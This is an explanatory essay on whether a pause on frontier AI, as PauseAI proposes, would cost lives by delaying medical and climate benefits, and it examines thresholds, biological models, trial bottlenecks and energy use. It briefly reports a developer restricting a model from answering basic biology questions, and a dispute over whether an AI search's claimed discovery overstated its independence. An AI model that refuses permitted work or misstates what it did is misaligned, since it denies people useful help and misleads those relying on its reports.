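# PauseAI's answer to the claim that pausing frontier AI would cost lives

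## What is the charge against a pause, and what does PauseAI say in reply?

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful general-purpose AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It is concerned about frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and above all about extinction risk, the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. It proposes an international pause of no fixed length. Many objections to a pause are practical, such as that governments will never agree to it or that some country will cheat. This section covers the moral objection that if frontier models would bring cures for diseases and help with climate change, holding them back would mean that people die whom the models could have saved.

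### The charge

The charge that a pause would cost lives starts from a promise made by the heads of AI companies. In the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis looked ten or more years ahead and spoke of "potentially curing maybe all diseases with AI" and of new energy sources such as fusion. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, which doubts the promise, includes similar statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman names climate change as well as cancer. As early as 2023, when thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did not sign and argued against it by citing AI's benefits for medicine and renewable energy, Common Dreams reported.

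Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, made the charge most clearly in a reply on 24 November to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024), which asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for the case against the group. Barnett gave the example of a cancer cure that arrives in 15 years when it could have arrived in 5. During those ten extra years, people would die whom the cure would have saved, and others would suffer through the disease without it. Barnett expects AI to speed up economic growth, technology and health care in general, so the same reasoning covers far more than cancer. Barnett would accept a delay that reduced extinction risk enough, but doubts that a pause would do so.

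The argument is much stronger if AI can do the research itself. About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has perhaps tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers. If an AI system could do their work, its owners could run hundreds of millions of copies, and someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 might reasonably expect it within a few years of the system's arrival. A pause would then delay most future medical advances at once, and the argument would hold even if only a modest fraction of the deaths during that delay were avoidable.

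The charge against a pause is that patients would die because research was slowed, and it can be made without blaming anyone for their deaths. Some people object to calling this killing. They say the disease kills the patient, and whoever slowed the research only failed to provide a benefit. That is a fair point about blame, but it makes little difference to the patient.

The charge assumes that cures depend on frontier models. If specialised medical systems would produce them anyway, halting frontier models would cause few extra deaths. The charge also assumes that the main bottleneck for cures is research, rather than clinical trials, manufacturing or funding.

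### PauseAI and its proposal

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. He is a database engineer who had earlier co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for online democracy, according to the notes to the podcast interview *Should we pause AI development*. Longterm Wiki lists Maxime Fournes as the current chief executive and Meindertsma as chair of the board. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that the group has built an organised presence in more than 15 countries on about $600,000 since 2023. They also stress that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach.

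PauseAI publishes its demands in a proposal that it occasionally revises. The main demand is a treaty to set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Every deployment and every large training run (the computation that produces a model) would need the agency's approval. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as an example of "large". Inspectors would track specialised chips, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers.

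Nobody could train a general system above a much higher threshold without a guarantee of safety. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) applied this rule to any model that meets one of three conditions: it has more than 10^12 parameters, it is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), or it is expected to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. PauseAI added the third condition because better training methods can make a smaller model dangerous, but it admits that this condition is tricky to enforce because it is hard to predict what a model can do before training it.

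Four months later, on 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold barely changed, but a regulator could now check it against a number. The 2025 version also applies the triggers to "general AI models", while the 2024 version applied them to all AI models. In both versions, PauseAI says it is not targeting narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task), such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI's diplomatic proposals changed more. It had wanted a summit and a treaty signed by every UN member state, but by 2025 it wanted a new and faster process that no single country could veto.

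A version dated 5 April 2026 has replaced both. It gives a sufficiently large coalition of countries the power to veto the deployment of even a *safe* superhuman system, including the instructions and values its developers give it (PauseAI, 2026). This addition is significant for the charge because a system that was safe and useful to the sick could still stay switched off if enough governments disliked the terms.

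The cost in lives depends on how long the pause lasts, and PauseAI has given more than one answer. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* first sets the condition for resuming as a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, in both the technical and the democratic sense, then further down the page as "provably safe AI" having become possible. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, PauseAI grants that the alignment problem, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, may have no solution, and writes that in that case the world should never train such systems. Yet in a March 2026 document on its international structure, PauseAI (2026) denies that it wants a permanent stop and asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place.

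Governments could conceivably agree on binding standards within a few years, but nobody knows whether a general system can be proven safe at all. A critic counting the deaths from a pause can fairly use the stricter wording, which requires that proof, and under which the delay may never end.

PauseAI's longer-term ideas could also increase the harm from a pause. The group would consider limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on advances in chips, including lithography and chip design. Limits on chips could slow narrow AI too, since it also runs on them.

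### What PauseAI has written about lost benefits

PauseAI says little in reply to the charge that a pause would lead to deaths, considering how often the objection comes up. Many of its pages are undated, so their order is approximate, but the earliest material is about whether the danger is real. On a flyer from 2023, PauseAI answers four objections: that dangerously powerful AI is a long way off, that AI would not want to kill anyone, that a pause is impossible because China would never agree, and that an AI without a body could not hurt people. The flyer does not mention patients who might die because of a pause.

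The chants at protests were no different. Marcus Abramovitch, another critic in Eevee's thread, complained about a video in which protesters call Hassabis and Amodei reckless and chant that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral "suck". The accusation is about risk, and protesters can hardly be expected to present a cost-benefit analysis in a chant.

PauseAI's *FAQ* has seventeen questions, including ones on China, funding and whether companies invented the risk as a marketing device, but none on disease or climate. The closest is whether PauseAI wants to ban all AI. PauseAI says it does not, and that almost all existing AI and most future models would remain legal. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, had made a similar distinction in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it denied that a six-month pause on training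 models larger than GPT-4 meant a ban on AI research. PauseAI also writes that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and that many had been excited about AI's potential to help humanity. That may well be true, but it describes the members and does not answer the objection that a pause would lead to deaths.

In its FAQ, PauseAI also cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 14% on average (the median was 5%), and asks whether the reader would board a test flight whose engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. The comparison is effective, but it leaves out the reason for flying. A passenger with a terminal illness, on the way to the only hospital with a cure, might accept odds that a tourist would refuse. PauseAI's side replies that AI companies are putting everybody on the plane, including those who would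 rather stay at home.

PauseAI comes closest to Barnett's concern on its page about how a pause might go wrong, where it concedes that a pause has costs. On pausing too early, it accepts that the world "might miss out on the benefits of AI" and that the risks have to be balanced against the costs of pausing. On pausing too long, it takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could grow until all AI development becomes taboo or illegal. Humanity would then never get the benefits, and might also run into other existential dangers that AI could have helped it avoid. This second concession goes further than Barnett's example because it recognizes that pausing for too long, like not pausing, could threaten human survival.

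PauseAI and its critic agree on the form of the question but disagree about the quantities. PauseAI's case on the quantities is thin. It asserts that the chance of catastrophe soon is "already large enough" to justify a pause now, but doesn't estimate the harm a pause would do. Without that estimate, "large enough" means little. PauseAI supports its claim with computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that, when a deadline is uncertain, one should do what would be best if the deadline were the earliest possible one. The rule guards against pausing too late, which PauseAI considers the most likely failure, but not against pausing too early.

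PauseAI proposes two safeguards against pausing too long: stating clearly when development should resume, and banning only the largest general models. The first is less reassuring because PauseAI's own texts disagree on the condition for resuming. The second matters more, and whether it works depends on how useful the systems that remain legal are for medicine.

Only one passage answers the objection directly. PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* lists the claim that AI is and will be really beneficial to the world, and replies in four sentences that it could be, that it could also be quite problematic, that people must consider both before developing a technology, and that more time would help them learn to do it safely. This is sensible, but someone who worries that a pause would delay a cure by ten years has already granted that AI has risks. They want to know why the delay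 is worth it, and the reply doesn't explain that.

Two other PauseAI pages cover related subjects but don't answer the charge. In *Theory of Change*, PauseAI calls pausing costly, but it means the money that companies and the power that countries would give up, which is why it expects none of them to pause alone. *Environmental impact of AI* criticizes the industry's energy use, water use and hardware but doesn't discuss what AI might do for the climate.

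Part of the explanation may be strategic. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a tool they would exchange for a better one, and argue that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs one clear demand. A group that thinks this way has little reason to publicize the downsides of its demand, even when it has acknowledged them elsewhere.

The rebuttal that people attribute to PauseAI is therefore partly a reconstruction. It consists of four replies, and they do not all have the same standing:

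1. Narrow AI would stay legal, which PauseAI states explicitly in its FAQ and its proposal, although the clearest promise that people could go on enjoying the benefits of safe systems below the threshold comes from the separate PauseAI US.
2. Frontier AI's energy use harms the climate, which PauseAI states explicitly about AI as a whole on its environmental page, but as a complaint against the industry and not as an answer to this charge.
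3. Climate solutions exist without AI, which PauseAI at most implies when it asks on the same page why society does not "ease up on excessive corporate tech".
4. Benefits are worth nothing if humanity dies out, which PauseAI implies with the aeroplane and with its warnings about pausing too late, without setting out the argument.

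## Would medical progress continue with narrow AI alone?

PauseAI's most concrete answer to the claim that a pause would cost lives is that medicine could keep using narrow AI. The strength of this answer depends on which systems count as narrow, and on how much of the hoped-for medical progress would come from them rather than from the general models that a pause would hold back.

### Which medical systems would stay legal

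PauseAI exempts narrow systems such as cancer image recognition, but it deliberately leaves "narrow" undefined. On its page about how a pause might go wrong, PauseAI says that models often improve at a narrow task by picking up wider abilities. Developers trained the model behind ChatGPT only to predict the next word, and it had to learn a lot about the world to do that well. A very powerful image generator might produce pictures of working computer code, and a law that exempted everything with a narrow purpose would exempt that generator too. PauseAI therefore relies on its three triggers (size, training compute and expected capability). It expects virtually all medical systems to stay below these triggers because such systems tend to be small.

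Both sides usually argue about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. PauseAI doesn't name AlphaFold on that page or in its proposal, but the system falls well below the triggers. AlphaFold 2, which made the system famous in 2020, has about 93 million parameters, according to *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025). That is less than one ten-thousandth of PauseAI's limit of 10^12.

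Training a model like AlphaFold 3, with about 500 million parameters, takes around 11 days on 128 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. If every chip ran the whole time at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, training would use 1.2 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). This is an upper limit, because chips run well below peak speed in practice.

AlphaFold 2's training compute has a rougher upper bound of about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, finds that the largest protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised models of AlphaFold's kind. One of the largest protein language models, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the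 AI Directives*. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, used more. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each letter) gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| System | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | at most about 6 × 10^22 | at least 170 |
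| AlphaFold 3 type | about 500 million | at most 1.2 × 10^23 | at least 80 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 17 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 |

AlphaFold is therefore far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but Evo 2 is close to it. In Epoch AI's data, the compute behind the leading protein and DNA language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate a successor to Evo 2 would pass the threshold a little over a year later, and a pause with no end date could easily last longer than that. The trend may not hold, though. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 systems, concludes that biological models are limited more by a shortage of good data than by compute, so their developers may never want a run that large. PauseAI might also exempt such a model, since its page about how a pause might go wrong applies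 the triggers to "large, general AI models". But PauseAI hasn't defined "general" either, and Epoch AI lists Evo 2 among general-purpose models.

In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI exempts narrow AI from the ban on training more powerful general systems, but it does not say the same of its separate rule that an international agency must approve large training runs. AlphaFold is below PauseAI's suggested threshold of one billion parameters, but Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM-100B are far above it and would need permission.

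PauseAI would also allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities, and regulators already worry about such capabilities in biology. A White House order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold a thousand times lower than the one for other models. Epoch AI's survey of biological models found documented safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models it included but in only 1.4% of the rest. An agency that strictly enforced PauseAI's rule might well hold back some of the tools that are supposed to make the pause tolerable for patients.

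### Are the useful systems and the dangerous ones the same?

The exemption is attractive if medicine and danger come from different kinds of AI. Guy Raveh argued that they do in a February 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026). Raveh wrote that most scientific advances so far seem to have come from biological tools like AlphaFold, while large language models have created most of the problems, so society could in theory speed up the tools and slow down the language models.

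Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can take over human jobs across the economy. Barnett argues that medicine depends on many other industries. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI machines widespread, because they need infrastructure such as large plants for liquefying helium, which research alone would never have built. For the same reason, Barnett doubts that better medical AI could by itself cure cancer or reverse ageing. General agents could help with the other industries too, but people fear them for that same breadth. Barnett thinks nobody can remove the danger without making the agents less useful.

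If Barnett is right, PauseAI's exemption protects the AI that matters least to patients. Restrictions on a general-purpose model have affected medical research in at least one case, which Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, describes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026). Anthropic feared that people might use its new model Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology. That made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than the weaker models before it.

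Beren (2026), in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*, argues that AI could keep advancing medicine during a pause. On this view, the serious danger comes from AI that does AI research, because it could repeatedly improve itself, and a model can be skilled at biology without having that ability. Models are good at what their developers train them on, and what they learn in one field transfers only weakly to others. Beren guesses that spending a whole frontier budget on biology would produce a model 10 to 100 times more capable in that field, with little risk that it would become an AI researcher. A pause aimed only at self-improvement might even speed up medicine for a while by pushing companies to put their money and chips into biology.

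Beren offers no experiment to support the 10-to-100 figure, and admits that this kind of pause would be much harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to check what data go into every big training run. Companies could argue that training on AI research helps with biology, and so end up with the dangerous model anyway. The argument is also hard to use on PauseAI's behalf. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training budgets passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 with xAI's Grok-3, so Beren's biology model would exceed PauseAI's compute limit at least tenfold, and PauseAI's own worry about narrow models that generalise is a reason to forbid it.

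An AI could plausibly become dangerous some years before it became very good at medicine. Unlike a weapon, a cure has to work safely in millions of different bodies, and somebody has to show that it does. Barnett argues that any AI able to exterminate humanity, for instance with advanced nanotechnology, could just as easily cure ageing. If the danger comes first, a pause during the gap would prevent more harm than that argument suggests.

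### What the two kinds of AI have done for medicine so far

AlphaFold's scientific record is excellent. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (August 2026) recounts that in 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for practically every human protein, after human researchers had spent about 50 years working out half of them. The predictions take minutes or hours and give researchers a starting point that might once have taken months or years to reach. Scientists have used them in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

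Its record in drug development is thinner. Pierson writes that AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised the field. Transformer reports that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026, although investors and companies put over $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drug begun in 2021 with AlphaFold's help could easily still be in trials. Moderna's cancer vaccine, which some enthusiasts credited to AI in 2026, entered its first trial in September 2022 after years of earlier work. Its developers did use machine learning, but of a kind common in biomedical research.

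There is also a scientific reason to expect less from the next AlphaFold. DeepMind had a large, clean database of known structures to train on, a clearly defined output, and a way to check the answers. Cancer, which is more than 200 diseases, offers none of these, and knowing the shape of every protein would not explain why a tumour spreads. Even within its own field, AlphaFold 3 mostly predicts a single static structure, as EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* explains, whereas proteins move and change shape as they work.

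The best clinical result for narrow AI comes from PauseAI's own example. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, cites the MASAI trial of breast screening, in which detection software contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which are found between screenings. A pause on frontier AI would not affect this software. Early detection matters because nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive five years, compared with about a third once it has spread.

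General models have contributed less to medicine than narrow ones, but they are newer and improving faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

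Nobody knew in early October what the enzyme system does, so any benefit to patients is a long way off. If Mestre is right, a human team already had the result and Claude saved little time. Still, AlphaFold cannot plan and run a search like this, and a lab with a thousand AI assistants working around the clock could try many more ideas. The search fits Barnett's account of where the gains would come from, though the databases already existed and the agents did not have to grow any cells.

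Much of the help from general models is more routine than that. Pierson's doctoral students describe an analysis of medical data in plain English and let the AI write the code. Novo Nordisk uses Claude to reduce the paperwork for clinical trials, according to Demsas's notes. None of this required a more powerful model than those already on sale.

### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies have misidentified the problem. The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so she is not a neutral party. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that medicine already has more brilliant scientists than it can use, and lacks good data, sensible incentives and quick ways to test treatments in people. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. The five-year survival rate was 20% when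 he fell ill, around 2011, and 14 years later it was 21.9%.

One of her main statistics is unsupported. She says that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, but that this has produced few cures. The Center for Humane Technology, which interviewed her, later noted that the figure comes from a 2011 paper that gives no method for it. Even if the figure were accurate, it would mostly measure how much people publish, which is a poor guide to what a much better researcher could do. The Center also corrected her claim that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, pointing to hepatitis C and some leukaemias.

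Pierson's version of the argument is more careful. She argues that AI does best in fields like chess, where it can play endlessly and get exact feedback. Cancer data are finite and come from experiments and trials that can go no faster than the biology they study, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. She adds that hospitals and laboratories have yet to make full use of the AI they have. Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast cancer, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries, so she is one of the patients people invoke when they say a pause would cost lives. But she says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect. She expects it to help, but wants to go slowly because of everything else it might do.

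The most useful evidence on trials comes from *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo's 2026 reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested that better drugs would shorten trials to about a year. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that share. But good candidates can still need long, expensive trials, as Teslo shows with osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on a type of rat that predicts the human response unusually well, and 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, against 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so to show that a drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

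Supporters of faster AI answer that abundant labour could loosen these limits too. The argument about hundreds of millions of AI researchers comes from Cotra and Piper's *The costs of caution*, although they too want AI development to slow down. A reader commented on the essay that scientists designed the COVID vaccine almost at once, and that trials, manufacturing and distribution took the time. Another replied that 100 million highly competent AI workers could have planned the use of every factory and truck, trained new staff and directed them in real time, and perhaps designed robots for the physical work. They might also find ways to verify a drug so reliably that human trials became unnecessary. Even if trials still took years, the second reader added, a cure due in 2200 could arrive by 2040.

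The part about manufacturing and distribution is convincing. The first COVID vaccines were authorised within a year, which suggests that effort can speed up a process everyone thought was slow. But COVID spread so fast that trials had their answer in months, and planning can't make fractures or Alzheimer's disease appear sooner. Replacing human trials is harder still, because an AI that could predict their results would have to learn from a great deal of data on people, and Teslo notes that such data come from trials. Kelsey Piper, the essay's co-author, has since become sceptical about language models and cancer. In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) asked where the promised scientific progress was. In a debate with Demsas a few months later, she argued that these models are good at tasks whose answers someone can verify, but that curing cancer involves many tasks whose answers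 nobody can verify.

A delay can still do harm when there are other bottlenecks, a point Javorsky's side tends to pass over. Suppose a drug needs eight years of trials after its discovery. If a pause postpones the discovery by ten years, patients get the drug ten years later, just as they would if the trials took one year. Slow trials are a reason to expect cures later than Amodei does, but they don't suggest that a pause would do less harm.

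The claim that a pause would lead to deaths is much weaker for diseases that nobody has measured properly than for diseases where the data already exist and a clever idea is missing. If researchers need until 2045 to collect enough measurements from ageing patients to understand a disease, an AI that arrives in 2030 would not have the data it needs until then. Delaying its arrival to 2040 would not harm those patients, provided the collecting continues during the pause.

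### What patients would keep and what they would wait for

Under a pause, patients and researchers would keep AlphaFold, screening software and the great majority of biological models. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, but the public database and prediction server remain available, and independent groups have built their own versions, according to Scientific American. Every improvement that needs no new AI would also remain possible. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves them, without waiting for the regulator, and Teslo's industry contacts say that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States. Existing drugs cure about 95% of hepatitis C patients who take them, yet two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to Demsas's notes.

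It is less clear what would happen to the general models that scientists use now. PauseAI's proposed ban applies to training, and PauseAI says almost all existing AI would stay legal. But it also wants to restrict models that can plan strategically and write code, which today's models do every day, including in Pierson's laboratory. If the agency withdrew these models, a pause would set medical research back as well as slow it.

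Patients would have to wait for the next generation of general agents, and possibly for the largest biological models. Beren expects the money and talent to move into medicine instead. Some might, but Teslo's osteoporosis example suggests that investors avoid diseases with long trials however good the science is, and a pause would not shorten those trials. Beren also concedes that progress in other fields would eventually fall behind what unrestricted AI could have achieved. The medical harm from a pause would therefore probably be small in the first few years, while hospitals and laboratories learn to use the tools they already have, and grow the longer the pause lasts.

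## Does a pause help or hurt the climate?

AI companies promise help with climate change as well as disease, so critics of a pause can argue that delaying clean technologies would also cause deaths, in heatwaves and storms that those technologies could have made milder. But AI uses a lot of electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, so a pause could also help the climate by reducing that demand.

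### PauseAI's case against AI's energy use

On its environmental page, PauseAI says that training one AI model can use more electricity than 100 US homes use in a year, that answering ChatGPT's users takes as much as a small city uses, and that all AI may use as much energy as a nation by 2027. It also says that data centres use billions of litres of drinking water for cooling and emit "billions of tons" of carbon dioxide.

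PauseAI also argues that AI hardware wears out and needs replacing about every four years, and that making it requires mines, refineries and toxic chemicals, most of them far from the people who use chatbots. Finally, it describes a cycle in which companies spend their profits from AI on chip factories and data centres, use these to automate more work, and so make more profit. PauseAI contrasts this with cryptocurrencies, which also use a lot of electricity but produce little of value and go bust. AI can do economically useful work, so its boom may not end by itself.

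PauseAI asks readers to learn about AI's pollution, talk to climate activists and organise a protest at a data centre. It doesn't mention a pause in this argument.

### Which of the figures are right?

The comparison with 100 homes fits GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. According to the blog post *How Much Energy Does AI Use?*, training it took roughly 1.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh). An American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At that rate, 1.3 GWh would supply about 120 homes for a year. The comparison is far too low for newer models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 310 GWh, enough for about 29,000 homes for a year. That estimate could be well off because xAI's public statements are vague, but not by the factor of about 300 that separates 29,000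 homes from 100.

The comparison to a small city is about right too. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives figures that imply about 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day at roughly 0.34 watt-hours each. That is also about what 29,000 homes use, so a year of ChatGPT's text answers would take about as much electricity as training Grok 4 did.

AI already uses as much electricity as PauseAI expected it to use by 2027. That expectation probably comes from a forecast, reported by Fortune (2023), that Nvidia's new AI servers would use over 85.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2027. Fortune compared this with the consumption of Sweden or Argentina. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, according to Ritchie. That is only about 0.5% of the world's electricity, and comparing it with a country's consumption makes it sound like more.

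PauseAI's figure of "billions of tons" is wrong unless it is a running total over a decade or more. In its 2025 analysis *AI and climate change*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put emissions from all data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes a year. That was 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes the world emitted by burning fuel, and AI was responsible for only part of the 180 million. In 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected about 350 million tonnes for 2035. IEA analysts wrote in the Italian journal RiEnergia that the figure would be 500 million even if AI spread much faster than expected.

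The IEA's figures leave out emissions from making chips, steel and cement for data centres, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out. PauseAI is right that people overlook the hardware. But manufacturing and construction would have to emit about ten times as much as the electricity does to bring the total to two billion tonnes a year.

PauseAI's claim about water use is, if anything, too cautious. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 alone consumed about 750 million litres, including the water consumed in generating the power. AI-focused data centres would consume about 280 billion litres a year at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average figure Epoch AI uses for cooling, though not all of it would have to be drinking water.

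The cycle is harder to check. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026. But the IEA also finds that data centres have become too expensive for the companies to fund by themselves. Much of the money has to come from investors who expect future profits, so the boom depends more on their confidence than PauseAI's cycle suggests. A pause could damage that confidence.

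### How much of this electricity would a pause save?

Existing models would stay legal under PauseAI's proposal, so people could keep using them. A pause would directly stop only the training of more powerful models, and sources disagree about how much of AI's electricity goes into training. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, quotes the IEA's 2026 finding that consumption has "shifted decisively from training to inference" (running finished models). The property firm JLL says in its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* that training drove most AI demand in 2025 and that inference could overtake it in 2027.

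They may be counting different things. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research computing at the three companies it examined, so training's share depends heavily on whether experiments count as training. No published breakdown resolves this. Ritchie calculates that even 10 billion fairly long text queries a day would account for only about 2% of the 155 TWh, and the largest known training runs used less than 1 TWh each. Companies don't disclose what uses the rest, but Ritchie suspects that much of it powers AI that people hardly notice, such as search summaries, social media feeds and advertising.

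Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic, one of the five, spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. If all five split their computing the same way, and electricity use tracked spending, a rough estimate is that frontier training and research used at most about 47 TWh. At data centres' average emissions per unit of electricity, that is about 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.06% of the world total.

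A pause might not save even that much, because the chips' owners would still want to earn money from them, most likely by selling more inference.

A pause could save more by preventing growth in energy use. Kauf (2026) explains in *Key questions on energy and AI* that a simple text answer now takes so little energy that the IEA's forecast depends on new uses that need more. The main example is agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents, video generators and models that reason at length can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a text answer. Businesses' use of reasoning models rose 320-fold in a year, according to OpenAI figures in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026).

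The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which would add about 310 TWh. If a pause prevented all of that growth, it would avoid roughly 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, or 0.3% of current emissions. A pause couldn't prevent all the growth, because capable agents are already on sale and many businesses have yet to adopt them. Ritchie adds that the IEA's scenarios for 2030 differ little because companies have already committed to much of the data-centre construction.

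The saving could be larger later. Epoch AI projects that the biggest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At 16 gigawatts, a 100-day run would use 38 TWh, over 120 times as much as training Grok 4 did.

The limits that PauseAI favours on better chips and algorithms, including the software that runs finished models, could increase AI's electricity use. According to the IEA, such improvements have cut the energy needed for a given AI task by at least a factor of ten a year. If they stopped, each answer from a legal model would keep using more electricity than necessary. But people might also ask for fewer answers than if the improvements continued, because, as Warwick Business School describes, efficiency makes AI cheaper and encourages people to use it more. Nobody has worked out which effect would be larger.

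The harm is clearest near particular data centres. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines to power the data centre where it trained Grok 4. A pause in force at the time could have prevented this, but so could a rule about the turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

There are more direct ways to cut AI's emissions than a pause. Technology companies already have contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of what their data centres consume, according to the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Governments could require the rest to be clean too, and that would cover inference, which PauseAI's proposal mostly doesn't restrict.

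### Do we already have the solutions?

If people can stop climate change without AI, a pause would do the climate little harm, but PauseAI doesn't make this argument. Only one of the roughly hundred pages in its index is about the environment, and the only relevant part of that page is the question about easing up on corporate technology.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, does make this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, its energy modeller Samuel Dotson (2026) writes that the world has known for decades what causes climate change and how to address it, and that solar panels and wind turbines have become cheap. Dotson argues that the fossil fuel industry and a lack of political will are holding progress back. AI can't fix either, he says, because policy depends on coalitions and public support, and governments already have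 plenty of technical analyses.

Dotson also argues that waiting for AI would increase total emissions. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so its effect on the climate depends on how much people emit over the years. In an illustrative comparison for the United States, cutting emissions quickly to reach zero in 2050 produces less than a quarter of the total emissions produced by waiting for a breakthrough and then cutting steeply.

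This is a good argument against postponing climate policy in the hope that AI will solve the problem. It is a weaker argument for a pause, which Dotson doesn't propose, since a government can build wind farms while companies train models. If AI would speed up decarbonisation, Dotson's point about accumulation counts against a pause, because the extra carbon dioxide from a ten-year delay would stay in the air long after the delay ended.

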